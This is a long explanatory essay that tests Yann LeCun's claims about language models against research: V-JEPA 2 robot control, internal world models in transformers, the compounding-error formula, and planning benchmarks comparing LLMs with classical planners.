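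At this point the system predicts hidden parts of videos but does not account for actions, so it is not a world model in LeCun's sense. The team therefore kept the encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with the arm's position and movements. The new predictor estimates the representation of the next frame from that of the current frame and a movement of the arm.

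To use the arm, the researchers gave the system a picture of the goal. Software generated hundreds of possible movements, and the predictor estimated where each would lead. The software kept the movements whose predicted results were closest to the goal picture, generated similar ones, and repeated this several times. The arm then made the chosen movement, the camera took a new picture, and the process began again.

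The team tested the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data, with ten trials of each task in each laboratory. It moved the arm to a given position in every trial. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and it picked up and moved a cup in 80% and a box in 65%. Oddly, it did worse with the box in the simpler task. The extra pictures described below may have helped with the longer one, or 20 trials may be too few to tell. Octo, an earlier robot model that learned by imitating demonstrations, scored between 0% and 15% on the four cup and box tasks.

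A comparison with Cosmos, a model that generates video, tests LeCun's argument more directly. Its developers had trained it on 20 million hours of video, and Assran and colleagues trained it further on the robot data. In one of the laboratories, Cosmos never picked up and moved either object, while V-JEPA 2 succeeded in 80% of trials with the cup and 50% with the box. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds. These results support LeCun's view that planning takes less computation when a model predicts abstract descriptions. However, the researchers believed that nobody had reported using Cosmos to control a robot before, and someone with more practice might get better results from it.

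V-JEPA 2 needed a good deal of help from the researchers. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. They also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. The system's predictions became less accurate the further ahead they went, because each one built on the last. LeCun makes a similar complaint about language models.

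V-JEPA 2's training data also weaken the child calculation. The model learned from more than a million hours of video, over 60 times as long as the four-year-old in LeCun's calculation has been awake, though at a much lower resolution. A four-year-old can reliably pick up a box, so the child's advantage over the model is not simply more hours of looking. JEPA is also not the only route to a working robot, since by November 2026 general-purpose language models could steer a simulated humanoid through many simple tasks.

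### Boards and maps inside language models

If next-token prediction taught a network only which words tend to follow which, the network should contain nothing that resembles the things the text describes. Researchers have tested this mostly on small models trained on games and maps, because they know exactly what the correct internal representation would be.

In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained 64 small programs called probes, one for each square, to work out from the network's internal activity whether its square was black, white or empty. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that the probes were wrong 26.2% of the time on an untrained network and 1.7% on the trained one.

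Later researchers found that even the simplest kind of probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the network's activity, could read the board if it labelled each piece "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. This addressed the objection that the probes had worked out the board and the network had not. Editing the board inside the network gave even better evidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that when researchers changed the activity to represent a flipped piece, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. The network was therefore using its internal board to predict moves.

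A language model trained on ordinary text provides similar evidence. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that probes could read the coordinates of cities and landmarks, and the dates of historical figures, from the activity of Meta's Llama 2. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) urges caution about results like this, because simple counts of which words appear near each other already contain a rough map of the world, so a probe may find something that was already in the data. That is a good reason not to give the network too much credit, but it counts against LeCun on whether text is enough, because it means the information is in the text.

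LeCun can object that a map is only a state, and that his definition also requires actions. Li and colleagues deliberately leave actions out of their definition. Othello-GPT partly meets LeCun's requirement. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that the network first updates its internal board after each move, then uses the board to predict the next one. That is "state, action, next state" for a move a player has already made, but it is not evidence that the network tries out several future moves and compares the results. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) argues that next-token prediction can also teach a model about consequences. When a text describes a situation, then an action, then what happened, predicting the last part means predicting the effect of the action.

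### When the internal model fails

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* why a high score for making legal next moves can mislead. They imagined a version of Connect Four, a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, with columns 1,000 discs high. A program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, will make a legal move more than 99% of the time because the columns are rarely full.

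The team then trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models nearly always chose a legal next turn, and they often found the shortest route. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that the routes implied, it contained streets in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The models also did badly when they had to take detours. Tests on Othello and logic puzzles gave similar results. The study became a standard citation for people who doubt that language models have world models.

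In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the inside of one of these taxi models and found an accurate map. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections from the model's activity with at least 90% accuracy. They also changed the activity so that it placed the taxi next to its destination, and checked whether the model's next turn led there. It did in at least one ride for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. The model also kept track of the direction of its goal.

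The illegal turns had another cause, which was overlap between the model's patterns for different intersections. The model had fit the patterns for more than 4,500 intersections into a small part of its internal space. On long rides far from the goal, which were very rare in training, the signal for the taxi's true position became weak, and the pattern for another intersection could override it. The model then made a turn that was legal at that other intersection but not at the taxi's true position. When the researchers strengthened the true signal or removed the interference, illegal turns became much less likely.

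This changes how to interpret the taxi study. The model had learned the streets from lists of directions alone, so text was enough, but it sometimes lost track of where it was. That distinction may matter little to a passenger, since a driver with a perfect map will still get lost if they don't know where the car is. In the forced-detour test, the model made an illegal turn on about a quarter of rides.

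*Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026), from the same month, reports a failure that looks more basic. It tested models on artificial worlds made of states and actions that followed strict rules, such as "right" always undoing "left". A model that has learned this rule and seen "left" lead from state 1 to state 2 should be able to infer that "right" leads from 2 back to 1. Models trained to predict each next state learned the examples perfectly but did no better than chance on unseen cases that followed from the rule.

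The researchers then hid the intermediate states during training, so that a model had to work out the result of two actions in a row. Average accuracy on the unseen cases rose to 96% for three of the kinds of rule they tested. But the new training did not help with rules about actions that repeat in a cycle, and a model that was 95% accurate on cases that needed one step of inference was only 49% accurate on cases that needed two.

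The same weakness appeared in models that learned from pictures of a simulated 3D room, so replacing text with vision does not remove it. With the new training, these models' accuracy on unseen cases rose from about 50% to between 83% and 93%. The researchers also gave small language models extra training on facts about families. Models trained on sentences such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera" had about 1% accuracy on unseen grandparents. After training that included "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", accuracy was 73%. The models were still learning by next-token prediction from text, and only the wording had changed. They did not learn from either wording that if Ines is Dana's parent, Dana is Ines's child.

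Some researchers see failures like these as support for LeCun's view. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) argues that next-token prediction models what people observe, not the situation that produces the observations, so language models lose track of things in long tasks. The paper adds that its results don't settle the general question of language models versus world models. The taxi model did represent the underlying situation, but not reliably enough.

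### A small text model of LeCun's own

On 29 October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun posted *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, which compares a text-trained JEPA with language models hundreds of times larger. The hypothesis is that as AI models grow, those trained on text and those trained on images represent the world in increasingly similar ways.

The researchers measured the similarity using 1,024 captioned images. For each image, they used a vision model, DINOv2, to find the ten most similar images, and a text model to find the ten captions most similar to that image's caption. They then counted how many of the ten captions belonged to the ten images. With two unrelated models, about 1% would match.

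The JEPA, with 109 million parameters, agreed with the vision model on 18.4% of neighbours. The best language model tested, Qwen2.5-72B, reached 15.4%, though it is about 660 times larger and learned from over 100 times as much text. A network of the JEPA's size that learned the same texts by next-token prediction needed 900 million training samples to reach 11.1%. The JEPA reached about the same level with 21.6 million, or 42 times fewer.

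Balestriero and LeCun attribute the gap to which pieces of data each method pairs. They trained the JEPA to give similar representations to different texts about the same image. These texts describe the same scene in different words, so the network learns to ignore the wording. Next-token prediction pairs the beginning of a document with its continuation, and the two share an author and a style as well as a subject. Balestriero and LeCun also prove that, under idealised conditions, JEPAs trained separately on text and on images will learn the same representation except for a rotation.

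The JEPA never received an image, but two-thirds of the texts it learned from were captions that software had generated from the images. In a smaller experiment, the researchers replaced those captions with paraphrases made from text alone, and agreement fell from 10.7% to 6.0%. The comparison with Qwen is therefore biased in the JEPA's favor. The comparison with next-token prediction is the stronger result because both methods used the same texts.

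The measure also doesn't test most of what people use language models for, such as answering questions, writing programs or planning tasks. The proof does not cover models that predict the effects of actions, which LeCun calls world models. The newest language models in this comparison date from 2024. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) quotes an AI influencer who responded to the paper with "Yann LeCun was right".

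He was partly right, since the paper is good evidence that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to learn representations that match those of a vision model. But it is weak evidence that text contains too little information about the world, because its best model learned only from text, though many of those texts came from software that could process images. The language models also agreed with the vision model about 15 times as often as expected by chance. The problem seems to lie more in how models learn from text than in text itself, and developers can work on that without waiting for a machine that learns like a child.

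## Whether errors multiply with every generated token

LeCun also objects to how language models write. A model adds one token at a time and never deletes one, so he sees each token of a long answer as another chance to make a mistake it can't undo. He spoke at *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023), a debate held at New York University on 24 March, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". He was still showing a version of that slide in September 2025.

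### The formula

LeCun set out the argument in a short Twitter thread, which the Japanese notes *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduce. Imagine every possible text as a path through a tree that branches at each token. Some of the paths are correct answers. Let e be the probability that a new token leaves all the correct paths. To give a correct answer of n tokens, the model has to stay on a correct path n times in a row, so

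P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

Even a small e greatly lowers the chance that a long answer is correct. The last column of the table gives the half-life, the number of tokens after which the chance of a correct answer has halved.

| Error rate per token (e) | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero | 69 tokens |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 693 tokens |
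| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 6,931 tokens |

A model that goes wrong on one token in a thousand would get a thousand-token answer, or about 750 words, right only about a third of the time.

In the thread, LeCun accepted that training can make e smaller, but said that it can never remove the problem and that a solution would have to give up autoregressive generation. On a slide in his University of Washington lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), he wrote that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

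The same formula gives a half-life of roughly 0.69 divided by e, so a model with a tenth of the error rate can write answers ten times as long with the same chance of being correct. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from assumptions like LeCun's and work out the length H at which a model's success rate falls to s. If p is the chance of getting a single step right, then H = ln(s) / ln(p). An improvement from 99% to 99.9% per step looks trivial on a test of short questions, but it multiplies H by ten. The formula therefore sets no maximum length unless e stops falling, and it doesn't predict whether that will happen.

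### Three assumptions

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but points out that it assumes the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and a model never recovers from an error.

LeCun has acknowledged that the independence of errors is an assumption. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun called it a strong assumption in his 2024 interview with Lex Fridman. His slides for a September 2025 seminar give the formula "assuming independence of errors", according to the trade news site PPC Land. But he kept his conclusion, and the same slide includes the words "not fixable".

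Independence matters because clustered errors affect fewer answers. Suppose a model misunderstands one question in ten and gets 1% of the tokens wrong in its answers to those questions, but makes no errors on the other nine. Its average error rate is 0.1%, as in the middle row of the table. Yet 90% of its 1,000-token answers are correct, whereas the formula predicts 37%.

The error rate is also unlikely to stay constant. Once a model has chosen the right method for a calculation, most of the remaining tokens may be easy. If e started at 1% and gradually fell, halving every 100 tokens, the chance of a correct answer would never drop below about 23%, however long the answer. But e could also rise, for example if the model used its earlier text less reliably as the answer grew, and the formula would then overestimate the chance of a correct answer.

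### What recovery changes

Dropping the assumption that errors are permanent makes the biggest difference. Suppose each new token takes a system off track with probability e if it is on track, and brings it back with probability r if it is off track. Miranda suggests testing whether a model of this kind or LeCun's formula fits real systems better.

Over a long text, the model must leave the track about as often as it returns. If A is the share of the time it spends on track, then A × e = (1 − A) × r, which gives

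A = r / (e + r)

With e = 1% and r = 10%, A is 0.10 / 0.11, or about 91%. The model gets close to this figure within about 50 tokens and stays there however many more it writes. With the same e, LeCun's formula gives a 1,000-token answer a 0.004% chance of being correct.

A model that can recover still has only a 0.004% chance of writing 1,000 tokens without a slip, while the 91% is its chance of being on track when it stops. Recovery therefore helps only if the end result is what counts and the mistake can be repaired. Someone solving an equation can cross out a bad line, but an agent that has deleted the only copy of a file or sent money to the wrong account can't undo the mistake by noticing it. If one mistake in a hundred can't be repaired, the chance of success again declines exponentially, although with e = 1% it halves about every 7,000 tokens instead of every 69.

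LeCun could reply that his definition already covers this. If a model writes something false and then corrects it, the whole text may still count as a correct answer, so the model never left the correct paths. On that reading, e includes only errors the model can't recover from. This preserves the formula but makes e much smaller than the rate of visible mistakes, so the fact that models often make mistakes no longer supports the alarming figures in the top row of the table.

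Models can sometimes correct themselves. Sawtell-Rickson gave a small Llama 3 model the opening "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple". The model continued by saying that this was not true and that he runs Facebook, though in some attempts it went on describing him as the head of another technology company.

A model is more likely to recover from an error when it gets new information from outside. Sawtell-Rickson points out that the world models LeCun prefers also accumulate errors. V-JEPA 2's robot arm worked despite this because its camera took a new picture after every movement. A coding agent can do much the same by running its program and reading the error messages.

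### Models misled by their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues measured how errors build up on a task that needs almost no intelligence. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers had supplied all the knowledge and the plan, so the model only had to carry out the plan.

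All but the smallest models got the first turn almost perfectly right. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below a 50% chance of a fully correct run within 15 turns when it had to answer without writing out any reasoning. A model with a steady 99% accuracy per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that low. Accuracy on individual turns dropped as the task went on, so LeCun's formula, which assumes a constant error rate, would have overestimated these models' chances of completing a long run without errors.

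The researchers suspected two causes. The growing length of the conversation might confuse a model, or its own earlier mistakes might lead it to make more. To separate these causes, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. When all the past answers were correct, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect. Accuracy fell as the researchers inserted more errors, and larger models were no more resistant to this effect. Sinha and colleagues call it self-conditioning and also found it in more realistic tests, including one in which agents shop on a simulated website.

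This is good evidence that errors are not independent, and the effect is in the direction LeCun would expect. But it disappeared in reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode were equally accurate at turn 100 whether all their past answers were wrong or all were right.

Reasoning models also did much better when they had to add up a long list of words in a single turn. The researchers measured the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not get beyond six words, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed more than 100. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and OpenAI's GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one mistake in 10,000 steps. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

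A reasoning model writes many more tokens than a model that answers directly. If every token carried the same risk of an uncorrectable error, the extra tokens should have made the reasoning model less accurate. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* argued, before there was much data, that a model can write a wrong answer, revise it and finish with the right one, so the probability of error can fall as well as rise.

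Keeping a running total is an artificial task that a calculator would do perfectly, but it is useful here because it separates carrying out a plan from making one. Sinha and colleagues conclude that critics have mistaken some failures on long tasks for an inability to reason.

### Is the fault in generation or in training?

Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model's mistakes lead it to make more because models are trained to predict the most likely next token. In ordinary text, a page full of wrong sums probably continues with another wrong sum, so a model that has learned to continue text will tend to produce one.

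Another LessWrong commenter, Razied, whose defence of LeCun the post quotes, gives an example from chess. A model analysing a game may write that a player has captured the queen when nobody has. Chess books rarely contain such errors, so the model has learned to treat whatever is already written as true. It continues as if the queen were gone, and its later moves make less and less sense. Researchers who train systems to copy an expert's actions have long had this problem, because the expert seldom gets into trouble and so the system never learns how to recover.

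Razied agreed with LeCun that language models were in trouble, but wrote that "this problem is not coming from the autoregressive part". Razied argued that a model trained on enough of its own mistakes, each followed by a correction, would stay coherent while still writing one token at a time. If Razied is right, developers can keep the current kind of system and change how they train it, instead of needing a new kind, as LeCun says they do.

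Razied doubted that anyone could collect enough examples, because the collection would have to be many times larger than the internet. With reinforcement learning, nobody has to write the corrections by hand. The model writes its own attempts, mistakes included, and training rewards the attempts that end well. Sinha and colleagues give this as one possible reason why reasoning models resisted their own errors. The other possible reason is that the software removes a reasoning model's notes from earlier turns, so the model may be paying less attention to its past. Ordinary models also did better when the researchers removed the earlier conversation.

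Razied also made a more mathematical argument, that the probability of a typical text from a language model, measured against human writing, shrinks in proportion to exp(−nτ), where n is the text's length and τ depends on how far the model differs from human writers. The post's author answers that factors like this appear whenever one compares two different processes over many steps. A reader wants a text that makes sense, and a text can make perfect sense even if a person was unlikely to write it.

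### A million steps without a mistake

Engineers have long built reliable machines from unreliable parts, usually by repeating work and comparing the results. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied this to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1). When earlier tests asked reasoning models to write out the whole solution at once, the models' success rate fell to zero beyond five or six disks.

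Meyerson and colleagues split the job into single moves and used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, that was not a reasoning model.

1. The software gives the model the rules, a strategy, the positions of the disks and the last move, and asks only for the next move and the new positions.
2. It asks the same question several times, until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
3. It throws away any reply that is too long or in the wrong format, because such replies were more often wrong.
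4. It passes the winning answer to a fresh copy of the model, which makes the next move.

The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

The arithmetic shows why voting is so effective. Suppose a single reply is right with probability p, and all the wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

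If one reply in a thousand is wrong and k = 3, about one step in a billion goes wrong, and the chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error is 99.9%. Without voting, that chance would be less than 1 in 10^455. The chance of a wrong step shrinks exponentially as k grows, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per step.

Voting works only if different replies to the same question don't all contain the same mistake. In two runs over 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong both times. Some moves in the full puzzle were unusually hard, however, and one took 18 rounds of voting. If a model is more likely than not to give a particular wrong answer, voting reinforces the error.

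The size of the steps also matters. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting on the final answers to their adding task helped very little. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of their method rises exponentially with the number of moves in each request, because two long answers seldom agree in every detail. Using a fresh copy of the model for each move also keeps a long record of earlier mistakes out of its input.

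LeCun could fairly say that this is the redesign he asked for. The language model chooses each move, but ordinary software splits up the work, counts the votes and keeps track of the disks. The researchers also supplied the strategy, and few real jobs divide so neatly into steps with one right answer each. Still, an autoregressive model produced every reply, so a system can avoid the build-up of errors that the formula predicts without replacing that model.

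### Failure rates on longer tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, has measured how their success rate falls as tasks get longer. Its 2025 study used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning. METR measured a task's length by how long a person takes to complete it. An agent's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes.

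Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that the results look like radioactive decay. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, its success rate on a task of length t is

S(t) = (1/2)^(t / T)

where T is the 50% time horizon. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of doing Monday's work has a 25% chance of doing Monday's and Tuesday's. The formula also predicts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15. For 99% success, the tasks would have to take less than a minute.

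Ord thought the pattern suggested that long tasks consist of many steps, that a mistake in any of them can ruin the whole task, and that agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes. This fits LeCun's view of the shape of the curve but doesn't support his claim that the problem can't be fixed. Ord attributes the growth of time horizons up to 2025 to a failure rate that halved every seven months. The rate per token must also be far lower than the usual examples suggest. If e counts only errors the agent doesn't repair, an agent that writes 50,000 tokens on a task and succeeds half the time has an e of about 0.0014%.

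In METR's data, people's success rate fell more slowly on longer tasks than the decay curve predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but the actual figure was above 20%. People may be better than AI systems at repairing their mistakes. Ord adds a more mundane explanation, that the group included people of different ability and the strongest would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

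In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a curve with an extra number, k, which shows whether the failure rate rises or falls during a task:

S(t) = exp(−(t / λ)^k)

Here λ sets the time scale. When k is 1 the failure rate is constant, and when k is below 1 it falls as the task goes on. Estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, an agent would succeed on about 20% of tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, while a constant rate predicts 6%. But the same curve predicts 99% success only on tasks less than a thousandth as long as that horizon, compared with about a seventieth under a constant rate.

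Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed in November that curves like these can't be used to determine how the failure rate changes within a task. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and the successes on long tasks come mostly from the easier ones. An agent's failure rate could be constant or even rising within every task, and the combined curve would still look as if the rate were falling.

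Zhao gets around this by looking at agents that attempted the same task more than once. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. For the leading models in METR's two public data sets, succeeding twice at a task was typically as likely as succeeding once at a task only 1.3 or 1.4 times as long. That suggests the failure rate rises as the task goes on, as we would expect if agents' early mistakes cause later ones.

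The evidence for a rising rate is not very firm. METR timed people on some tasks and estimated the time for others. When Zhao kept only the timed tasks in the newer data, the result was no longer statistically clear for any leading model. Long tasks may also be harder per minute than short ones, which would produce the same numbers even if errors did not build up. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task.

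LeCun is right that long work is difficult for language models when nothing checks it along the way, and self-conditioning can make it harder than his formula implies. But he has not shown that the difficulty is permanent. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues on theoretical grounds that errors do compound in autoregressive generation, but that checks during the work slow the decline in reliability where each part can be tested against what came before. Mathematics and programming are well suited to such checks, and AI systems have produced very long proofs that a computer has verified line by line. A long legal opinion or a business plan has no such test, so a mistake on the second page may go unnoticed until someone acts on it.

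## Whether language models can plan and reason

Mistakes that build up over a long answer would limit a language model even if it reasoned well, but LeCun thinks it doesn't. In March 2024 he said that language models "can't really reason and they certainly can't plan" (quoted in the LessWrong post *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*). His reasons were that a model spends the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the question is, and that it doesn't compare possible outcomes before settling on one.

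### The same computation for every token

To produce a token, a language model passes the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, once. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun pointed out that anyone who knows the length of an answer can therefore calculate how much work went into it. If each token costs C and the answer has n tokens, the total is

C × n

The computation per token increases slightly as the text grows, but, as he points out, it doesn't depend on how difficult the question is. A model that must reply with a single word uses about as much computation on an easy question as on one that no computer could ever settle, whereas people spend longer on harder problems.

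A language model does about the same amount of computation for each token, but the number of tokens it writes can vary. A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens of working before a one-word answer uses about 20,000 times as much computation on the question as a model that answers at once. The working also acts as a memory. Few people can multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, but many can do it on paper, because they can write down each intermediate result and use it in a later step.

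LeCun told Fridman that many systems would be able to plan within a few years, but that their blueprint would be "extremely different" from that of autoregressive language models. In the design he described, a network takes a question and an abstract representation of a rough answer, and returns a number that is low when the answer is good. The system adjusts the representation in small steps to lower that number, taking more steps for harder questions, and turns the result into words only at the end.

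OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, six months after the interview and kept most of its workings secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its own reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025. R1 is an ordinary autoregressive model that DeepSeek trained further with reinforcement learning, so its basic design is nearly the same as that of earlier language models.

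### Search by generating and choosing

LeCun's other objection is that planning requires search. A chess program considers many moves, estimates where each would lead and picks the best. "There's no search in a pure LLM", he told Manyika in their published conversation. He added that some newer systems have a language model produce many candidate answers and a separate network choose among them. Manyika called this a form of search, and LeCun agreed. He said one component has to propose branches and another has to evaluate them, so that the system can drop the bad ones before there are too many to handle.

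The method can turn a weak model into a strong system. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 300, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 95%. This takes 300 times as much computation as a single attempt, which is why LeCun told Fridman that this kind of search is "horribly inefficient" compared with gradually improving one answer. He may be right, but inefficient planning is still planning, and companies have shown that they will pay for the computation.

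The more serious limitation is that something has to recognise the successful attempt. Making 300 attempts is far better than making one if there is a perfect checker, but no better if the checker can't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

*GenePlan* (2026) shows what the method can do with a fairly old model. The system used GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, to write programs that solve whole families of planning problems, and improved the programs by a process modelled on evolution. The measure was the cost of a reference plan divided by the cost of the system's plan, so 1 is a match. The evolved programs averaged 0.91. Fast Downward, a classical planner, averaged 0.93 with 30 minutes per problem. (Classical planners are conventional programs that search systematically through sequences of actions, and they contain no language model.)

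### A rhyme chosen in advance

Even without writing out its reasoning, a model may look ahead a little. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by researchers at Anthropic in March 2025, traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". The researchers found that before the model began the second line, its internal activity represented two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The model then wrote a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit".

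The researchers interfered with this activity to check that it mattered. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a new line that led up to "green". So an ending the model hadn't written yet partly determined the words in the middle of the line.

This is evidence that a next-token predictor can take account of more than the next token. Training may encourage looking ahead, because the middle of a rhyming line is easier to predict if you know how it will end. But the model looked ahead fewer than ten words here, and the researchers did not show that it worked out the consequences of each ending and compared them, which is what LeCun means by planning.

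### Stacking blocks

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University has tested language models on planning since 2022. Its best-known test has 600 problems, each with three to five blocks on a table. The model has to say which blocks to move, and in what order, to turn one arrangement into another. The solutions take two to 16 steps. The researchers also made a disguised version that renames the objects and actions but keeps the same rules. A system that works through the rules should do equally well on both.

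Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, found that ordinary language models did much worse on block-stacking problems when the wording was disguised. The best model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the plainly worded problems, but no model reached 5% on the disguised ones. Telling GPT-4 how to translate the disguised words back raised its score only to 10%. The models seemed to rely on familiar descriptions of block-stacking rather than on the rules, and the evidence at that point strongly supported LeCun's view.

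The same paper tested o1-preview in the week after its release. The model solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of the disguised ones, and 37.3% when the researchers replaced the names with random strings of characters. The average time per problem rose from 40 seconds for the plain version to 83 for the disguised one and 111 for the random strings, which shows that the model can devote more work to harder problems. In a follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), the model solved 94% of problems about delivering packages and 52% of the disguised versions.

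o1-preview was still an unreliable planner. On 110 larger block problems, which needed at least 20 steps, its success rate was under 24%. Given 100 problems with no solution, it correctly identified 27 as unsolvable and produced a full plan for 54. Fast Downward solved all 600 of the original problems in about a quarter of a second each. o1-preview also cost $42 per hundred problems, while none of the ordinary language models cost more than $2.

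### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which many people took as proof that reasoning models don't reason. The paper tested models on four puzzles that could be made steadily larger. One was the Towers of Hanoi. In another, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, made 25 attempts at each size and could write up to 64,000 tokens.

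On every puzzle, the models' accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Shortly before that point, they began to write out less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. A person puts more work into a harder problem, at least until they give up. In two of the puzzles, the models failed at about the same size even when the researchers gave them the exact procedure to follow.

Puzzles with longer solutions were not always harder for the models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Towers of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but could not solve the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11. The researchers suspected that the training data contained fewer examples of the river puzzle.

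*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that appeared within days, mainly objected that the models had scored zero on some river puzzles that had no solution, since six or more pairs can never cross in a boat for three. Lawsen also blamed the length of the answers, but at about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, and most models failed before nine. He explained this by saying that the models stopped before reaching the limit, and he quoted one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". When he asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, the models he tried nearly always got it right, though he ran only a few trials.

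Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the two disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they used only river-crossing puzzles that had a solution, the model easily solved one with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, which takes about 200 moves. It had more trouble with five pairs and a boat that holds three, where very few sequences of moves work. For the Towers of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time to remove the problem of length, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without finishing.

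So Lawsen was right about the river and only partly right about the disks. But the disks are a poor test of planning. A model that can write a correct program for the puzzle knows the method, which is in many textbooks, and each move follows from a simple rule. The models couldn't apply that rule hundreds of times without a slip. Apple's own experiment also suggests this, because giving the models the procedure would have helped if their problem was finding one, and it didn't. Sinha and colleagues measured the same weakness with running totals, and Meyerson and colleagues later got a small model through 20 disks by having it vote on every move.

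### Language models against classical planners

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports the most demanding planning test so far, and its results include a Google model from 2026. The test used eight kinds of problem from an international planning competition, with 45 new examples of each so that no model could have seen the answers. The block-stacking problems had up to 477 blocks. The models could not use tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The classical planners used for comparison, including two winners from the 2023 competition, had 30 minutes per problem.

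| System | Solved, out of 360 | Solved with all names disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

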